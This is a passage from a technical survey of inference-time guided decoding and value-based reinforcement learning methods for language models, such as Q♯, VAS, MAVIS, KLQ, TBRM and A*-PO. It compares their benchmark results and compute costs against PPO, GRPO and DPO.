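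Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, try to limit the damage by guiding fewer tokens. Their method applies the value network only where the reference model is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities. Across several Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, results usually peaked when the method guided between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens. Guiding more brought no gain and sometimes lowered the score.

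The choice of tokens mattered as well as their number. Guiding randomly selected tokens did worse than guiding uncertain ones. Guiding only the first part of the response worked fairly well for safety but poorly for general helpfulness. When Hu and colleagues strengthened the guidance, guiding every token sometimes lowered scores considerably, while selective guidance could benefit from the extra strength. A noisy value network would likely have this effect, but the experiments do not separate noise from other conflicts between the value network and the language model.

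Their value network also differs from those of VAS and Q♯. It learns from existing collections of responses, so its predictions do not describe what the reference model would write next. It is trained only to make the average of the values along a response match the final reward. For a three-token response with a reward of 1, the values 1, 1, 1 and 3, 0, 0 fit equally well, so the loss does not determine what any single token is worth. In tests where every token was guided, this loss still worked better than the usual one, which matches the value at every position to the final reward. A separate reward model scored Qwen3-1.7B on a set of general instructions at 1.8 without guidance, 3.1 with the usual loss and 5.5 with the new one.

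Selective guidance reduces the number of places where errors can enter, but unlike backtracking, it cannot correct them. The best entropy threshold was about 1.0, which in nats is slightly less than the entropy of a choice between three equally likely tokens. Every choice in the three-letter example is above that threshold, so the method would guide every letter and the bias towards "a" would build up as before. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss a harmful token when the model is confident about it, because low entropy means no guidance is applied.

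## What guided decoding achieves and what it costs

Guided decoding avoids retraining a large model but adds computation for every token the model generates. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how guided decoding compares with PPO and DPO, and with other uses of the same computing time, such as sampling several responses and keeping the best.

### Summaries and dialogue

Han and colleagues compared VAS with PPO and DPO in 2024, using Llama models with 7 billion parameters. The models are now old, but the experiment is one of the more direct comparisons between guiding a model's decoding and changing its weights.

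The summarisation experiments used SEAHORSE, a dataset of 96,000 summaries with human ratings. Separate reward models scored three qualities: attribution (whether the source text supports everything in the summary), coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness. VAS and PPO started from the same fine-tuned model and optimised the same rewards. GPT-4 then judged pairs of summaries. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which it preferred the VAS summary.

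| Opponent | Average | Attribution | Conciseness | Main ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 75.0 | 73.1 | 74.9 | 77.0 |
| PPO | 60.1 | 64.8 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| PPO with tree search | 57.0 | 62.2 | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| FUDGE | 59.7 | 59.2 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| Best of 128 | 49.1 | 49.7 | 49.2 | 48.3 |

FUDGE is an older form of guidance that uses a classifier trained on partial texts. Best-of-128 samples 128 summaries from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest reward. VAS does far more computation per token than a plain PPO model, so the row for PPO with tree search gives a fairer comparison. The search gives PPO the same amount of computation as VAS, and VAS still won 57 per cent of the comparisons.

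On attribution and main ideas, VAS also earned more reward than PPO at any given KL divergence. On conciseness, PPO earned more reward, but GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries. PPO had apparently learned to increase its reward in ways that did not improve the summaries. Han and colleagues may have made this worse by using the PPO checkpoint with the highest reward. An earlier checkpoint might have earned less reward but done better with GPT-4.

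The dialogue experiments used Anthropic's dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. VAS won 55 per cent of its comparisons with DPO and did about as well as best-of-128. PPO did badly, even after the researchers tried three implementations and more than 20 combinations of settings. This is evidence that PPO was hard to tune, but not that a well-tuned PPO would lose. Xu and colleagues reported no such failure on dialogue in their study of PPO's implementation choices.

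The comparison with DPO is uneven too. DPO learned from a fixed set of preference pairs, while VAS could score new responses with a trained reward model. Online DPO with the same reward model would have been a closer match.

VAS kept more of the starting model's other abilities than DPO did. When the two methods were matched for win rate on dialogue, VAS scored 31.1 per cent on multiple-choice medical questions and DPO scored 25.9, compared with 33.8 for the starting model. Each question has four options, so DPO did little better than guessing. However, the test favours guidance because it uses only the probabilities of the four answer labels. The value network could influence only a single token, while DPO had changed the network that processes the question.

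### The star-graph test

Zhou and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can remove a bad habit that a model learned in pre-training. In their task, several arms of equal length lead from a central node. The prompt lists the connections between nodes and gives the centre and a goal, which lies at the end of one arm. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal.

Pre-training on correct paths teaches the model a shortcut. During training, it always sees the correct path so far. Once it has the first node of an arm, each later node has only one possible successor, which it can look up in the list. Only the first node requires planning, because the model has to work out which arm leads to the goal. The model learns the lookup but not the planning, so on a new graph it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end. With d arms, it succeeds one time in d.

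The researchers trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 random graphs until they had this habit, then used another 200,000 graphs for fine-tuning. REINFORCE used a reward of 1 for a correct path and −0.1 for a wrong one. DPO used pairs of a correct path and a wrong path that the model had produced. RPO, which adds a likelihood term to the DPO loss, used the same pairs. For Q♯ and Controlled Decoding, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the correct paths from the wrong ones.

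Q♯ and Controlled Decoding came close to 100 per cent accuracy on new graphs. REINFORCE and RPO stayed at 1/d or below, where d is the number of arms in the graph. DPO fell to zero on graphs with five arms of length five and on those with three arms of length eight, because it lowered the probability of both the correct and the wrong paths. This is an extreme case of likelihood displacement.

The task suits guidance unusually well. It has only one hard decision, and the frozen model already gives the right choice a probability of one in d. With d = 5 arms and β = 0.1, an accurate value network multiplies the odds of the correct arm by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises accuracy from 20 per cent to over 99.9. After the first node, the outcome is almost certain, so the plain Q and the soft-optimal Q are nearly equal. This explains why Controlled Decoding did as well as Q♯, and it means the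 test doesn't show that either kind of Q is better.

The reason the policy-based methods failed is less clear. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a network has difficulty unlearning a shortcut. If so, the benefit may come from using a second network for planning, whatever role that network plays. Comparing classifiers with different starting weights would help settle this, but they do not do so.

The losses may also differ in what they reward. DPO scores the whole path, so a model can widen the margin by making a wrong final node less likely, and it can identify such a node without planning. A value network that predicts after the first node can be accurate only if it computes where the arm leads.

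According to the paper's abstract, methods such as PPO can fail to fix shortcuts, but the experiment did not include PPO with a critic. REINFORCE also used a learning rate one-tenth that of the other methods. The result therefore shows that guidance can correct a mistake that three particular training runs did not, but changing the weights in another way might also correct it.

### Results in mathematics

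The mathematics tests involve many decisions per response and use models that people have deployed. Zhou and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value network to guide 8-billion-parameter Llama models, with β = 0.1. All the models had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one response each and the KL divergence from the reference model.

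| Reference model | Test | Unguided | Controlled Decoding | Q♯ | KL, Controlled Decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.80 | 8.69 |

Llama 3's gain of 9.3 points on GSM8K is far too large to be due to chance. The gains on MATH are less certain because that test has 500 problems, which gives a score near 45 per cent a standard error of about two points. Q♯ beats Controlled Decoding by only 0.6 points on GSM8K and 1.4 to 2.2 points on MATH.

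The difference in divergence is much clearer. In every row, Q♯ was more accurate than Controlled Decoding with less than half the KL.

Zhou and colleagues also compared Q♯ and Controlled Decoding across a range of β on held-out GSM8K problems. Q♯ was more accurate at the same divergence from the reference model, and its results depended less on β. When they strengthened the guidance, Controlled Decoding moved so far from the reference model that it solved fewer problems than the unguided model.

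One of the paper's hand-picked examples asks how many dozen biscuits a person needs to eat two a night for 30 days. Both the guided and unguided models worked out that the total is 60 biscuits. The unguided model then guessed seven dozen, while the guided one divided by 12 and answered five.

A small value network can also help a much larger model. On MATH, the 1-billion-parameter network raised Llama 3.1 70B's score from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1. For Llama 3 70B, the gains were only 0.8 and 1.1 points, or four to six problems.

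The mathematics experiments do not include PPO or GRPO, but *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) gives a rough idea of what those methods can add. On 500 MATH problems, PPO raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 42.8 to 70.2 per cent, and GRPO raised it to 78.2. Llama 3.1 8B started from a similar score and gained 2.8 points from Q♯.

The two gains are not directly comparable, because the Qwen model had no instruction tuning and so had more to learn. PPO's gains were much smaller in the ReDiPPO experiments, where the models had already been extensively fine-tuned. A fair test would apply Q♯ and GRPO to the same model, with the same problems and number of rollouts.

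### The cost of each token

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a model's parameter count is a rough measure of its compute per token. Let m be the compute per token of the frozen model, n that of the value network, and k the number of candidate tokens the value network scores at each step. Guided decoding uses m + kn per token of the response, compared with m for a fine-tuned model and N(m + r) for best-of-N, where r is the compute per token of the model that scores the finished responses.

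The table applies these formulas, in billions of parameters per token of the final response. Guidance scores 20 candidates unless stated otherwise.

| Set-up | Cost | Multiple of the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 8B model | 8 | 1 |
| 8B model, 1B value network | 8 + 20 × 1 = 28 | 3.5 |
| 8B model, 1B network that scores the whole vocabulary in one pass | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1.1 |
| Best of 8 from an 8B model, 1B scorer | 8 × 9 = 72 | 9 |
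| 70B model, 1B value network | 70 + 20 × 1 = 90 | 1.3 |
| 7B model, 7B value network | 7 + 20 × 7 = 147 | 21 |
| Best of 128 from a 7B model, 0.8B scorer | 128 × 7.8 ≈ 1,000 | 143 |

Guidance therefore adds little computation when the value network is much smaller than the model it guides, and much more when the two are the same size, as in the main VAS experiments. A smaller network produces somewhat worse results. When Han and colleagues guided the 7B dialogue model with a 1B network, the guided model beat the starting model in 68 per cent of comparisons, but guidance from the 7B value network did better.

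Scoring the whole vocabulary at once takes much less computation than scoring candidates separately. In the Q♯ tests it lost only about a point of accuracy, which may be worthwhile for a threefold saving. It did worse in the VAS summarisation tests. Scoring more candidates does not always improve results. On conciseness, with β fixed at 0.2, VAS did better with 10 or 20 candidates than with 100 or 200.

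Decoding time depends on more than the amount of arithmetic. According to the table, VAS needs about a seventh of the computation of best-of-128, but Han and colleagues measured it as only 4.4 times faster, excluding the time best-of-128 spends on scoring. Best-of-N can generate its responses in parallel, so with enough hardware it takes little longer than generating a single response. Guided decoding has to run the value network before choosing each token. The single-pass method in Q♯ reduces this delay by reading the network's weights from memory once for all 20 candidates, although it still does the arithmetic for each of them.

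Guidance takes less compute to train than fine-tuning but more to run. Suppose both methods train once on the same number of tokens, and a training step takes three times as much compute as a forward pass. If one unit is the compute for a 1B model's forward pass on one token, policy-gradient training of an 8B model without a critic takes 8 + 24 = 32 units per token, including generation. Training a 1B value network to guide that model takes 8 + 3 = 11. Guidance therefore saves 21 units per training token but uses an extra 20 for every token it serves, so the saving is gone once the model has generated about as much text as was used in training. For a 70B model, the saving is 207 units per training token, and it takes about ten times as much generated text to use it up.

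### Guidance against choosing among responses

Zhou and colleagues also used their value network to score complete responses, which allows a comparison between guiding every token and picking a good response afterwards. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Method | GSM8K, unguided | GSM8K, guided | MATH, unguided | MATH, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 69.1 | 78.4 | 43.9 | 46.7 |
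| Most common answer of 8 | 85.8 | 88.1 | 57.0 | 60.1 |
| Highest-scoring response of 8 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| Vote of 8, weighted by score | 88.5 | 89.2 | 59.2 | 60.6 |

The GSM8K columns use Llama 3 8B and the MATH columns use Llama 3.1 8B. Guidance raised the accuracy of a single response by 9.3 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on MATH. Using the same value network to pick the highest-scoring of eight unguided responses raised it by 16.8 and 10.1 points. When the network was already used to choose among eight responses, guiding them as well added only 0.7 and 1.4 points to the accuracy of the weighted vote.

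Best-of-8 takes about two and a half times as much computation as one guided response, so this does not prove that selection is the better use of computation. One guided response takes about as much computation as three unguided ones, and the paper gives no result for best-of-3. But selection also stays close to the reference model, with a KL divergence of at most ln 8 − 7/8 ≈ 1.2 nats per response, compared with 2.65 for Q♯ on GSM8K.

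Zhou and colleagues point out that a guided 8B model, voting over eight responses, solves 60.1 per cent of MATH problems, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B with one response. They suggest it as an alternative where resources are limited. With 9 billion parameters rather than 70 billion, it needs far less memory. But by the same arithmetic as before, generating eight guided responses takes 8 × 28 = 224 units of compute per token, more than three times as much as one response from the larger model.

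### Guiding fewer tokens

The sparse method of Hu and colleagues reduces compute by guiding only the tokens where the frozen model is uncertain. If it guides a fraction f of tokens, the value network processes k candidates at those positions and one token elsewhere, since it still has to process the whole text. The compute per token is then proportional to m + n(1 − f + fk), where m and n are the sizes of the frozen model and the value network. For a 14B model with a 4B value network and 20 candidates, guiding every token gives 94, and guiding a fifth of them gives about 33.

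In tests on safety, helpfulness and honesty, guiding about 20 per cent of tokens usually matched best-of-8 with roughly a quarter of the computation. The approach also worked when a value network of 4 billion parameters guided Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion. Combining it with best-of-N matched the quality of best-of-N alone with a third to a sixth as many passes through the language model.

They also compared guided base models with the developers' extensively fine-tuned instruct versions. With 20 to 40 per cent of tokens guided, the Qwen3 base models matched or beat their instruct versions on most of the benchmarks. Llama 3 base models caught up on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, because their unguided text was less fluent and guidance can only choose among the continuations a model produces.

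The comparison with instruct models needs caution. One reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family provided the value network's training scores, and another judged the results. The two are built on different language models, but they may share preferences that the instruct models never learned to satisfy. Hu and colleagues report the same trends among full guidance, sparse guidance and search with GPT-4o as the judge, but they mention no such check for the instruct models.

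Developers cannot skip training a value network and apply an ordinary reward model to partial text instead. Hu and colleagues tested ARGS, which uses a reward model this way, on the Qwen3 1.7B base model. On general instructions, ARGS lowered the model's score from 1.8 to −9.6, whereas their own value network raised it.

### Changing the reward after training

PPO and DPO build one trade-off between reward and divergence into the weights, while guided decoding lets a developer change it for each request by adjusting β. Han and colleagues trained a value network to favour short responses, and the average length fell steadily as they strengthened the guidance. A network for formality moved explanations of data compression from jokes to technical prose. A developer can get similar control over a fine-tuned model by also running the reference model and adjusting the ratio between their probabilities,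 as in proxy tuning, but this requires two large models.

Guidance can also combine separately trained rewards. For the three summary qualities, Han and colleagues added the outputs of three value networks, which improved all three rewards together. PPO, trained on the sum of the rewards, switched between them during training and ended up favouring one. Averaging the weights of three PPO models also did worse than VAS.

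Carleton and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this use with their method, MAVIS. It has one value network of about a billion parameters for each reward and lets the user set how much each reward counts. They guided Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour in dialogue, and towards quality and factual consistency in summaries. For each pair of rewards, they plotted the combinations of scores that each method could reach.

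MAVIS reached better trade-offs between objectives than two methods that merge separately trained PPO models, one by averaging their parameters and the other by combining their token probabilities. With the 7B model, it matched or exceeded PPO models trained specifically for each of six weightings of the objectives. Online DPO, with the desired weighting written into the prompt, sometimes did as well or better, but it responded poorly to changes in the weighting.

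The researchers also used a Qwen model to judge responses, weighting helpfulness and harmlessness equally. MAVIS won 56.5 to 67.5 per cent of comparisons with the two merging methods. It won 62 per cent of comparisons with online DPO using the 13B model, but only 35.5 per cent using the 7B model. These figures come from 100 prompts, each judged with the responses in both orders.

The stopping rule used to train MAVIS weakens the comparison with PPO. Carleton and colleagues kept adding training rounds until MAVIS earned a higher average reward than the baselines on the test prompts, at a similar or lower divergence. The baselines had no such rule, so a lead on those prompts is partly a product of the procedure. The size of the lead therefore means little, but the experiment still shows that guidance can match these PPO models.

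Adding the values is also only an approximation for MAVIS, because MAVIS aims at soft-optimal values. With M rewards, the computation per token rises to m + Mkn. For a 7B model, two value networks of 1.1 billion parameters and 20 candidates, this means evaluating 51 billion parameters per token, compared with 14 billion for running two fine-tuned 7B models and combining their probabilities. MAVIS saves memory and makes it easy to add a reward, but it does not save computation at this size. Carleton and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may also take longer than fine-tuning one model per reward.

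### Models with closed weights

Guidance needs the frozen model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can work through an API that returns them. Han and colleagues used this to guide GPT-3.5 in operating a home-search tool. They collected its answers to 8,000 queries, recorded which ones succeeded and trained a 1B value network on the results. During generation, the API returned the five most likely next tokens, and the value network reweighted them.

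Guidance raised the success rate from 17.4 to 27.9 per cent when the prompt only described the tool, and from 62.8 to 84.5 per cent when it also contained a worked example. The example alone helped more than guidance alone. The experiment did not include a fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5.

This arrangement requires a separate request for each token. A 100-token answer to an 800-token prompt takes 100 requests, which together send about 85,000 tokens of input instead of 800, unless the provider stores the earlier text between requests. The arrangement also stops working if the provider hides the probabilities. The studies of VAS, Q♯, MAVIS and sparse guidance report only benchmark experiments, so they give no evidence of how guidance performs in a large service.

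## Training the language model itself as a value function

Guided decoding runs two networks at generation time, a frozen language model and a value network. Several methods since 2024 need only the language model. They train it to predict future reward, using a loss from value-based reinforcement learning, and the same update changes the text it writes.

### One network, two readings

The soft-optimal Q function and the optimal policy satisfy

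Q(s, a) = V(s) + β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)].

The work on DPO used this identity to compute advantages from a trained policy. Brown and colleagues use its right-hand side to define a Q function from any policy π and any function V. Conversely, any Q function determines exactly one V and one policy through the formulas that guided decoding uses. A network that outputs π and V therefore also defines a Q function, and fitting that Q function to data changes π.

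In the running example, the reference model chooses between methods A and B with equal probability, β is 0.5, and the correct Q values are 0.59 for A and 0.14 for B. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the network predicts the same Q for A and B. It can fit the correct gap of 0.45 between the two Q values only by changing its probabilities. The log odds of A against B must rise to 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, which gives A a probability of 0.71, the same as under the optimal policy. Training reaches this probability without a separate policy loss.

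A Q function built from this identity starts out generating text exactly as the reference model does, whereas one with random starting weights would produce gibberish.

V still has to come from somewhere, and this is where the methods differ most.

### KL-regularised Q-learning

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the method of Brown and colleagues, adds a small output layer to the policy network to predict V. In each round, the current policy writes responses, and training minimises

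L = E[(Q(s, a) − G)²],

where Q is the sum of V and the scaled log-ratio, as above. The target G is a λ-return:

G_t = Q(s_t, a_t) + δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …,

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t).

The software computes the targets before the update and holds them fixed. Substituting the definition of Q into δ_t gives r_t − β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). This is the temporal-difference error that PPO computes when it subtracts the KL penalty from each token's reward, so the sum of the errors is PPO's advantage. In the earlier three-token example, which had no KL penalty, the targets are 0.96, 0.99 and 1.00, the same as for PPO's critic.

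PPO fits its critic to such targets and uses the advantages in a separate policy loss, whereas KLQ has a single loss. If a token's target is above its predicted Q, the update raises both V and the token's probability. All the tokens that could follow a partial text share the same V, so over many rollouts V comes to fit what their targets have in common, and the log-ratios fit the differences.

Proposition 4.1 of the KLQ paper makes the link with PPO precise. It uses cautious targets, which move only a fraction α of the way from the current Q to the λ-return. Repeatedly fitting Q to these targets gives the same sequence of policies as maximising, in each round,

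E[ρA] − b · KL(π ‖ π_old) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with b = β(1 − α)/α,

where π_old is the policy from the previous round and ρ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The original PPO work included a variant with such a penalty in place of the clip, although it measured the divergence in the opposite direction. A smaller α means a stronger pull towards the previous policy: b equals β at α = 0.5 and 9β at α = 0.1.

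The equivalence holds if each round minimises its loss exactly, the model can represent any Q function, and the training data give every token some probability after every partial text. A real network trained with a few gradient steps on a few hundred responses meets none of these conditions. Brown and colleagues set α to 1 in all their experiments, which makes b zero and so removes the penalty for moving away from the previous policy. The version they tested also has no clip.

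The squared loss alone does little to limit how far the policy moves. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.10 and an advantage of 0.59. If V stays fixed and β is 0.5, the loss keeps raising the probability until it reaches about 0.33, whereas PPO's clipping would stop the increase at 0.12. At the β of 0.05 that Brown and colleagues used, even a probability of 1 would not bring the loss to zero. In practice, the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch (four in these experiments) limit the change.

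Brown and colleagues used KLQ and PPO to train Pythia-1B, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts and to write the next reply in a conversation. Each run covered 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four A100 processors, with almost no difference between the methods. The two finished with similar regularised rewards, although KLQ lagged slightly at times on dialogue. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence was also about the same when they varied β. KLQ's result is more impressive because the settings came from an existing implementation whose developers had tuned them for PPO.

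GPT-4o mini judged KLQ's responses better than PPO's more often than not at every β tested on both tasks, most clearly for summaries with a strong KL penalty. Each comparison used only 32 prompts, each judged twice with the order of the responses swapped. Even if all 64 judgements were independent, a win rate near 50 per cent would have a standard error of about six points. The consistent results are some evidence that KLQ is better, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Brown and colleagues suggest that KLQ's more principled treatment of the KL penalty could explain the advantage, and they describe their experiments as preliminary.

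### One residual for the whole response

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, remove the value head as well. (They are a different group from the one behind VC-PPO.) Their method, TBRM, starts from the soft Bellman equation, which requires Q(s_t, a_t) to equal r_t + V(s_{t+1}). The amount by which a network violates this equation is the Bellman residual. Replacing Q by the identity gives the residual for one token:

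V(s_t) + β log [π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t)] − r_t − V(s_{t+1}).

When these are added up over a response, each V cancels against the one from the next token. Only the value of the prompt remains, since the value after the last token is zero. TBRM squares the total:

L = (V(x) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y))².

In the running example, V is 0.41, and the scaled log-ratios of the optimal policy are 0.59 for a correct answer and −0.41 for a wrong one. Adding V to each gives 1 and 0, which equal the rewards, so both residuals are zero.

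TBRM computes V(x) from the language model's logits, the raw scores the network gives each vocabulary token before converting them to probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so that number has no meaning in ordinary training, and TBRM uses it to store the value. TBRM treats each logit as log π_ref(a | s) + Q(s, a)/β, so V(s) is β times the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits.

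Training the language model itself as a value function removes the need for a critic. PPO also needs importance ratios and clipping because its gradient is correct only for text from the current policy. The TBRM residual should be zero for every response, no matter which model wrote it, so the loss has the same ideal solution on text from earlier or other models. TBRM needs only one response per prompt because it computes V(x) from the network instead of from a group average.

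The derivation relies on text generation being deterministic. In the earlier web-search example, where the two kinds of page are equally likely and have values of 1 and 0, the correct Q for starting the search is 0.5, so the residual is 0.5 or −0.5 on every attempt. Training could reduce the squared loss by moving the values of the two pages towards each other, which would make both wrong. The usual fix is to sample two independent outcomes from the same situation, which is often impossible. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026), which applies TBRM to arithmetic, credits the whole-response loss with avoiding this problem. But the derivation by Yuan and colleagues avoids it because text generation is deterministic, so the problem would return for a model that uses tools.

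### What the convergence theorem promises

Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective when trained on responses generated by any fixed source policy. The remaining gap shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of responses. It grows with the length of the responses, the number of parameters and the mismatch between the source policy's responses and those of the policies the network can represent. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights gives the optimal logits exactly, that the logits are bounded and vary smoothly with the weights, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss, though it does not show that gradient descent does so.

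For a loss on whole responses, Yuan and colleagues' bound adds up the mismatch at each position between the target policy and the policy that generated the data. It compares how often the two policies reach a given state and take a given action there. Multiplying the mismatches instead could suggest that this loss needs far more data than a loss on single tokens. If each token in a 1,000-token response is 1 per cent likelier under the target policy than in the data, the whole response is about 21,000 times likelier.

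This helps a lot in problems where many paths lead to the same state, such as a maze. A language model's state, however, contains every earlier token, so only one path leads to it. The mismatch at the last position therefore equals the mismatch for the whole response, which is again a factor of 21,000. The theorem still guarantees that off-policy data leads to the right answer in the limit, but it gives little reason to expect a practical amount to be enough.

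### TBRM against PPO and GRPO

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 17,400 competition problems. Every run took 760 steps, with 128 prompts per step and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. PPO sampled one response per prompt and GRPO sampled four, so they ran TBRM with each setting. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 32 attempts per problem for AIME and AMC.

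| Model and method | Responses per prompt | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | – | 5.0 | 1.9 | 24.9 | 63.4 | 16.5 | 30.8 |
| 1.5B, PPO | 1 | 11.4 | 4.5 | 46.6 | 72.2 | 26.8 | 36.0 |
| 1.5B, TBRM | 1 | 13.2 | 5.6 | 48.6 | 72.2 | 27.2 | 35.7 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 4 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 49.9 | 71.2 | 28.7 | 37.5 |
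| 1.5B, TBRM | 4 | 14.3 | 6.9 | 52.0 | 72.2 | 30.5 | 36.1 |
| 7B, before training | – | 10.6 | 2.8 | 31.6 | 67.4 | 13.2 | 29.3 |
| 7B, PPO | 1 | 25.4 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 76.4 | 33.8 | 39.3 |
| 7B, TBRM | 1 | 24.1 | 13.2 | 63.4 | 78.6 | 36.4 | 41.5 |
| 7B, GRPO | 4 | 28.9 | 10.7 | 66.8 | 79.8 | 36.0 | 42.5 |
| 7B, TBRM | 4 | 30.5 | 13.1 | 68.4 | 79.8 | 36.4 | 44.1 |

With the same number of responses per prompt, TBRM scored higher than the baseline in 16 of the 24 comparisons, tied in four and scored lower in four. With one response, it scored below PPO on OlympiadBench with the smaller model and on AIME 2024 with the larger one. With four, it scored below GRPO on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, both with the smaller model. Its average lead was about 0.8 to 1.3 points, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" the baselines is a little strong. TBRM also used a higher learning rate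 than PPO's policy (2 to 2.5 millionths compared with one millionth), which might explain some of its faster early progress.

The savings in computing are clearer. With the 7B model and one response per prompt, TBRM used a third less GPU memory than PPO and took 22.5 per cent less time per step, because it has no critic to run or update. With four responses, it used about as much time and memory as GRPO. TBRM with one response ran 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four. Its average score was only 0.8 points lower with the 1.5B model and 1.3 points lower with the 7B model.

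These runs do not test the off-policy guarantee, because each step trained the model only on responses it had just generated.

### Computing the value before training

A*-PO uses the same squared residual but computes V(x) in advance. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, rely on the result behind Q♯, that the soft-optimal value is an average over responses from the reference model. Their method has two stages:

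1. The reference model writes eight responses to each training prompt. The estimate of V(x) is β log of the average of exp(r/β) over the eight.
2. The current policy writes one response to each prompt in a batch. Training fits β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] to r(x, y) − V(x), the response's advantage under the optimal policy.

If two of the eight responses are correct and β is 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 × ln[(2 × 7.39 + 6)/8] ≈ 0.48. A correct response has a target of 0.52, and a wrong one has a target of −0.48. The first stage needs no gradients and can run in parallel on fast generation software. The estimates then stay fixed, so the second stage needs neither a critic nor a group of responses.

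Brantley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 7,500 problems from MATH, using four H100 processors. The table gives the training time and the average percentage accuracy over MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023. REBEL is a related method that fits the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt. The times for A*-PO include its first stage.

| Method | Hours, 1.5B | Hours, 3B | Hours, 7B | Accuracy, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
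|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | – | 25.2 | 31.9 | 38.9 |
| PPO | 10.8 | 13.6 | 20.5 | 32.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
| GRPO | 15.0 | 18.3 | 20.2 | 33.5 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| REBEL | 10.3 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 50.2 |
| A*-PO | 6.9 | 8.8 | 11.0 | 33.6 | 38.9 | 50.3 |

A*-PO matched or slightly beat PPO and GRPO while taking roughly half to two-thirds as long, and it finished closest to the reference model at every model size. In the MATH runs, its peak memory was 2 per cent lower than PPO's for the smallest model and 17 per cent lower for the largest, and almost the same as GRPO's. The abstract gives a memory saving of over 30 per cent, but in these runs A*-PO saved that much only in comparison with REBEL.

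GRPO sampled only two responses per prompt in these experiments. A pair provides a training signal only if one response is right and the other wrong, which happens at most half the time. GRPO normally uses larger groups, so the accuracy comparison probably understates what it can do, although larger groups would also have made it slower.

On longer reasoning, A*-PO was about as accurate as PPO and GRPO and took less time to train. Brantley and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and tested it on 120 problems from four contests. Average accuracy rose from 15.2 per cent to 21.6 with A*-PO, 21.5 with PPO and 21.0 with GRPO. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO. PPO solved more of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, 55.0 per cent compared with 50.8 for A*-PO, a difference of five problems.

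Eight responses per prompt from the reference model seem to be enough, since accuracy on MATH500 rose with the number of responses and levelled off at about eight. Dropping the problems that none of the eight responses solved cut training time by 28 per cent without lowering accuracy.

Brantley and colleagues prove that their approach comes close to the optimal policy's reward without a special exploration mechanism, if the reference model has some minimum chance of solving each problem. The lower that chance, the more responses the first stage needs. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that both stages use the same β, but the experiments used a β of 0.5 in the first stage and 0.001 in the second.

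### Why the squared loss behaves like a policy gradient

That mismatch is large. If the reference model solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, the soft-optimal value is 0.41 at β = 0.5 but 0.998 at β = 0.001. With the value set to 0.41, a correct answer has a target of 0.59, so at β = 0.001 its log-ratio would have to reach 590 nats. An answer that starts with a probability of 0.2 can gain at most 1.6 nats. The method works even though the loss cannot get close to zero.

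The gradient explains why. Half the squared residual has the gradient

(V(x) + β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − r(x, y)) · β ∇log π(y | x),

plus a term for V(x) if the network learns it. When the current policy has just written y, V(x) acts as a baseline, so it cancels on average and affects only the noise. What remains is −β times the gradient of the KL-regularised objective. A descent step on the squared loss is therefore, on average, a REINFORCE step with a KL penalty, and a wrong V(x) does not change its direction.

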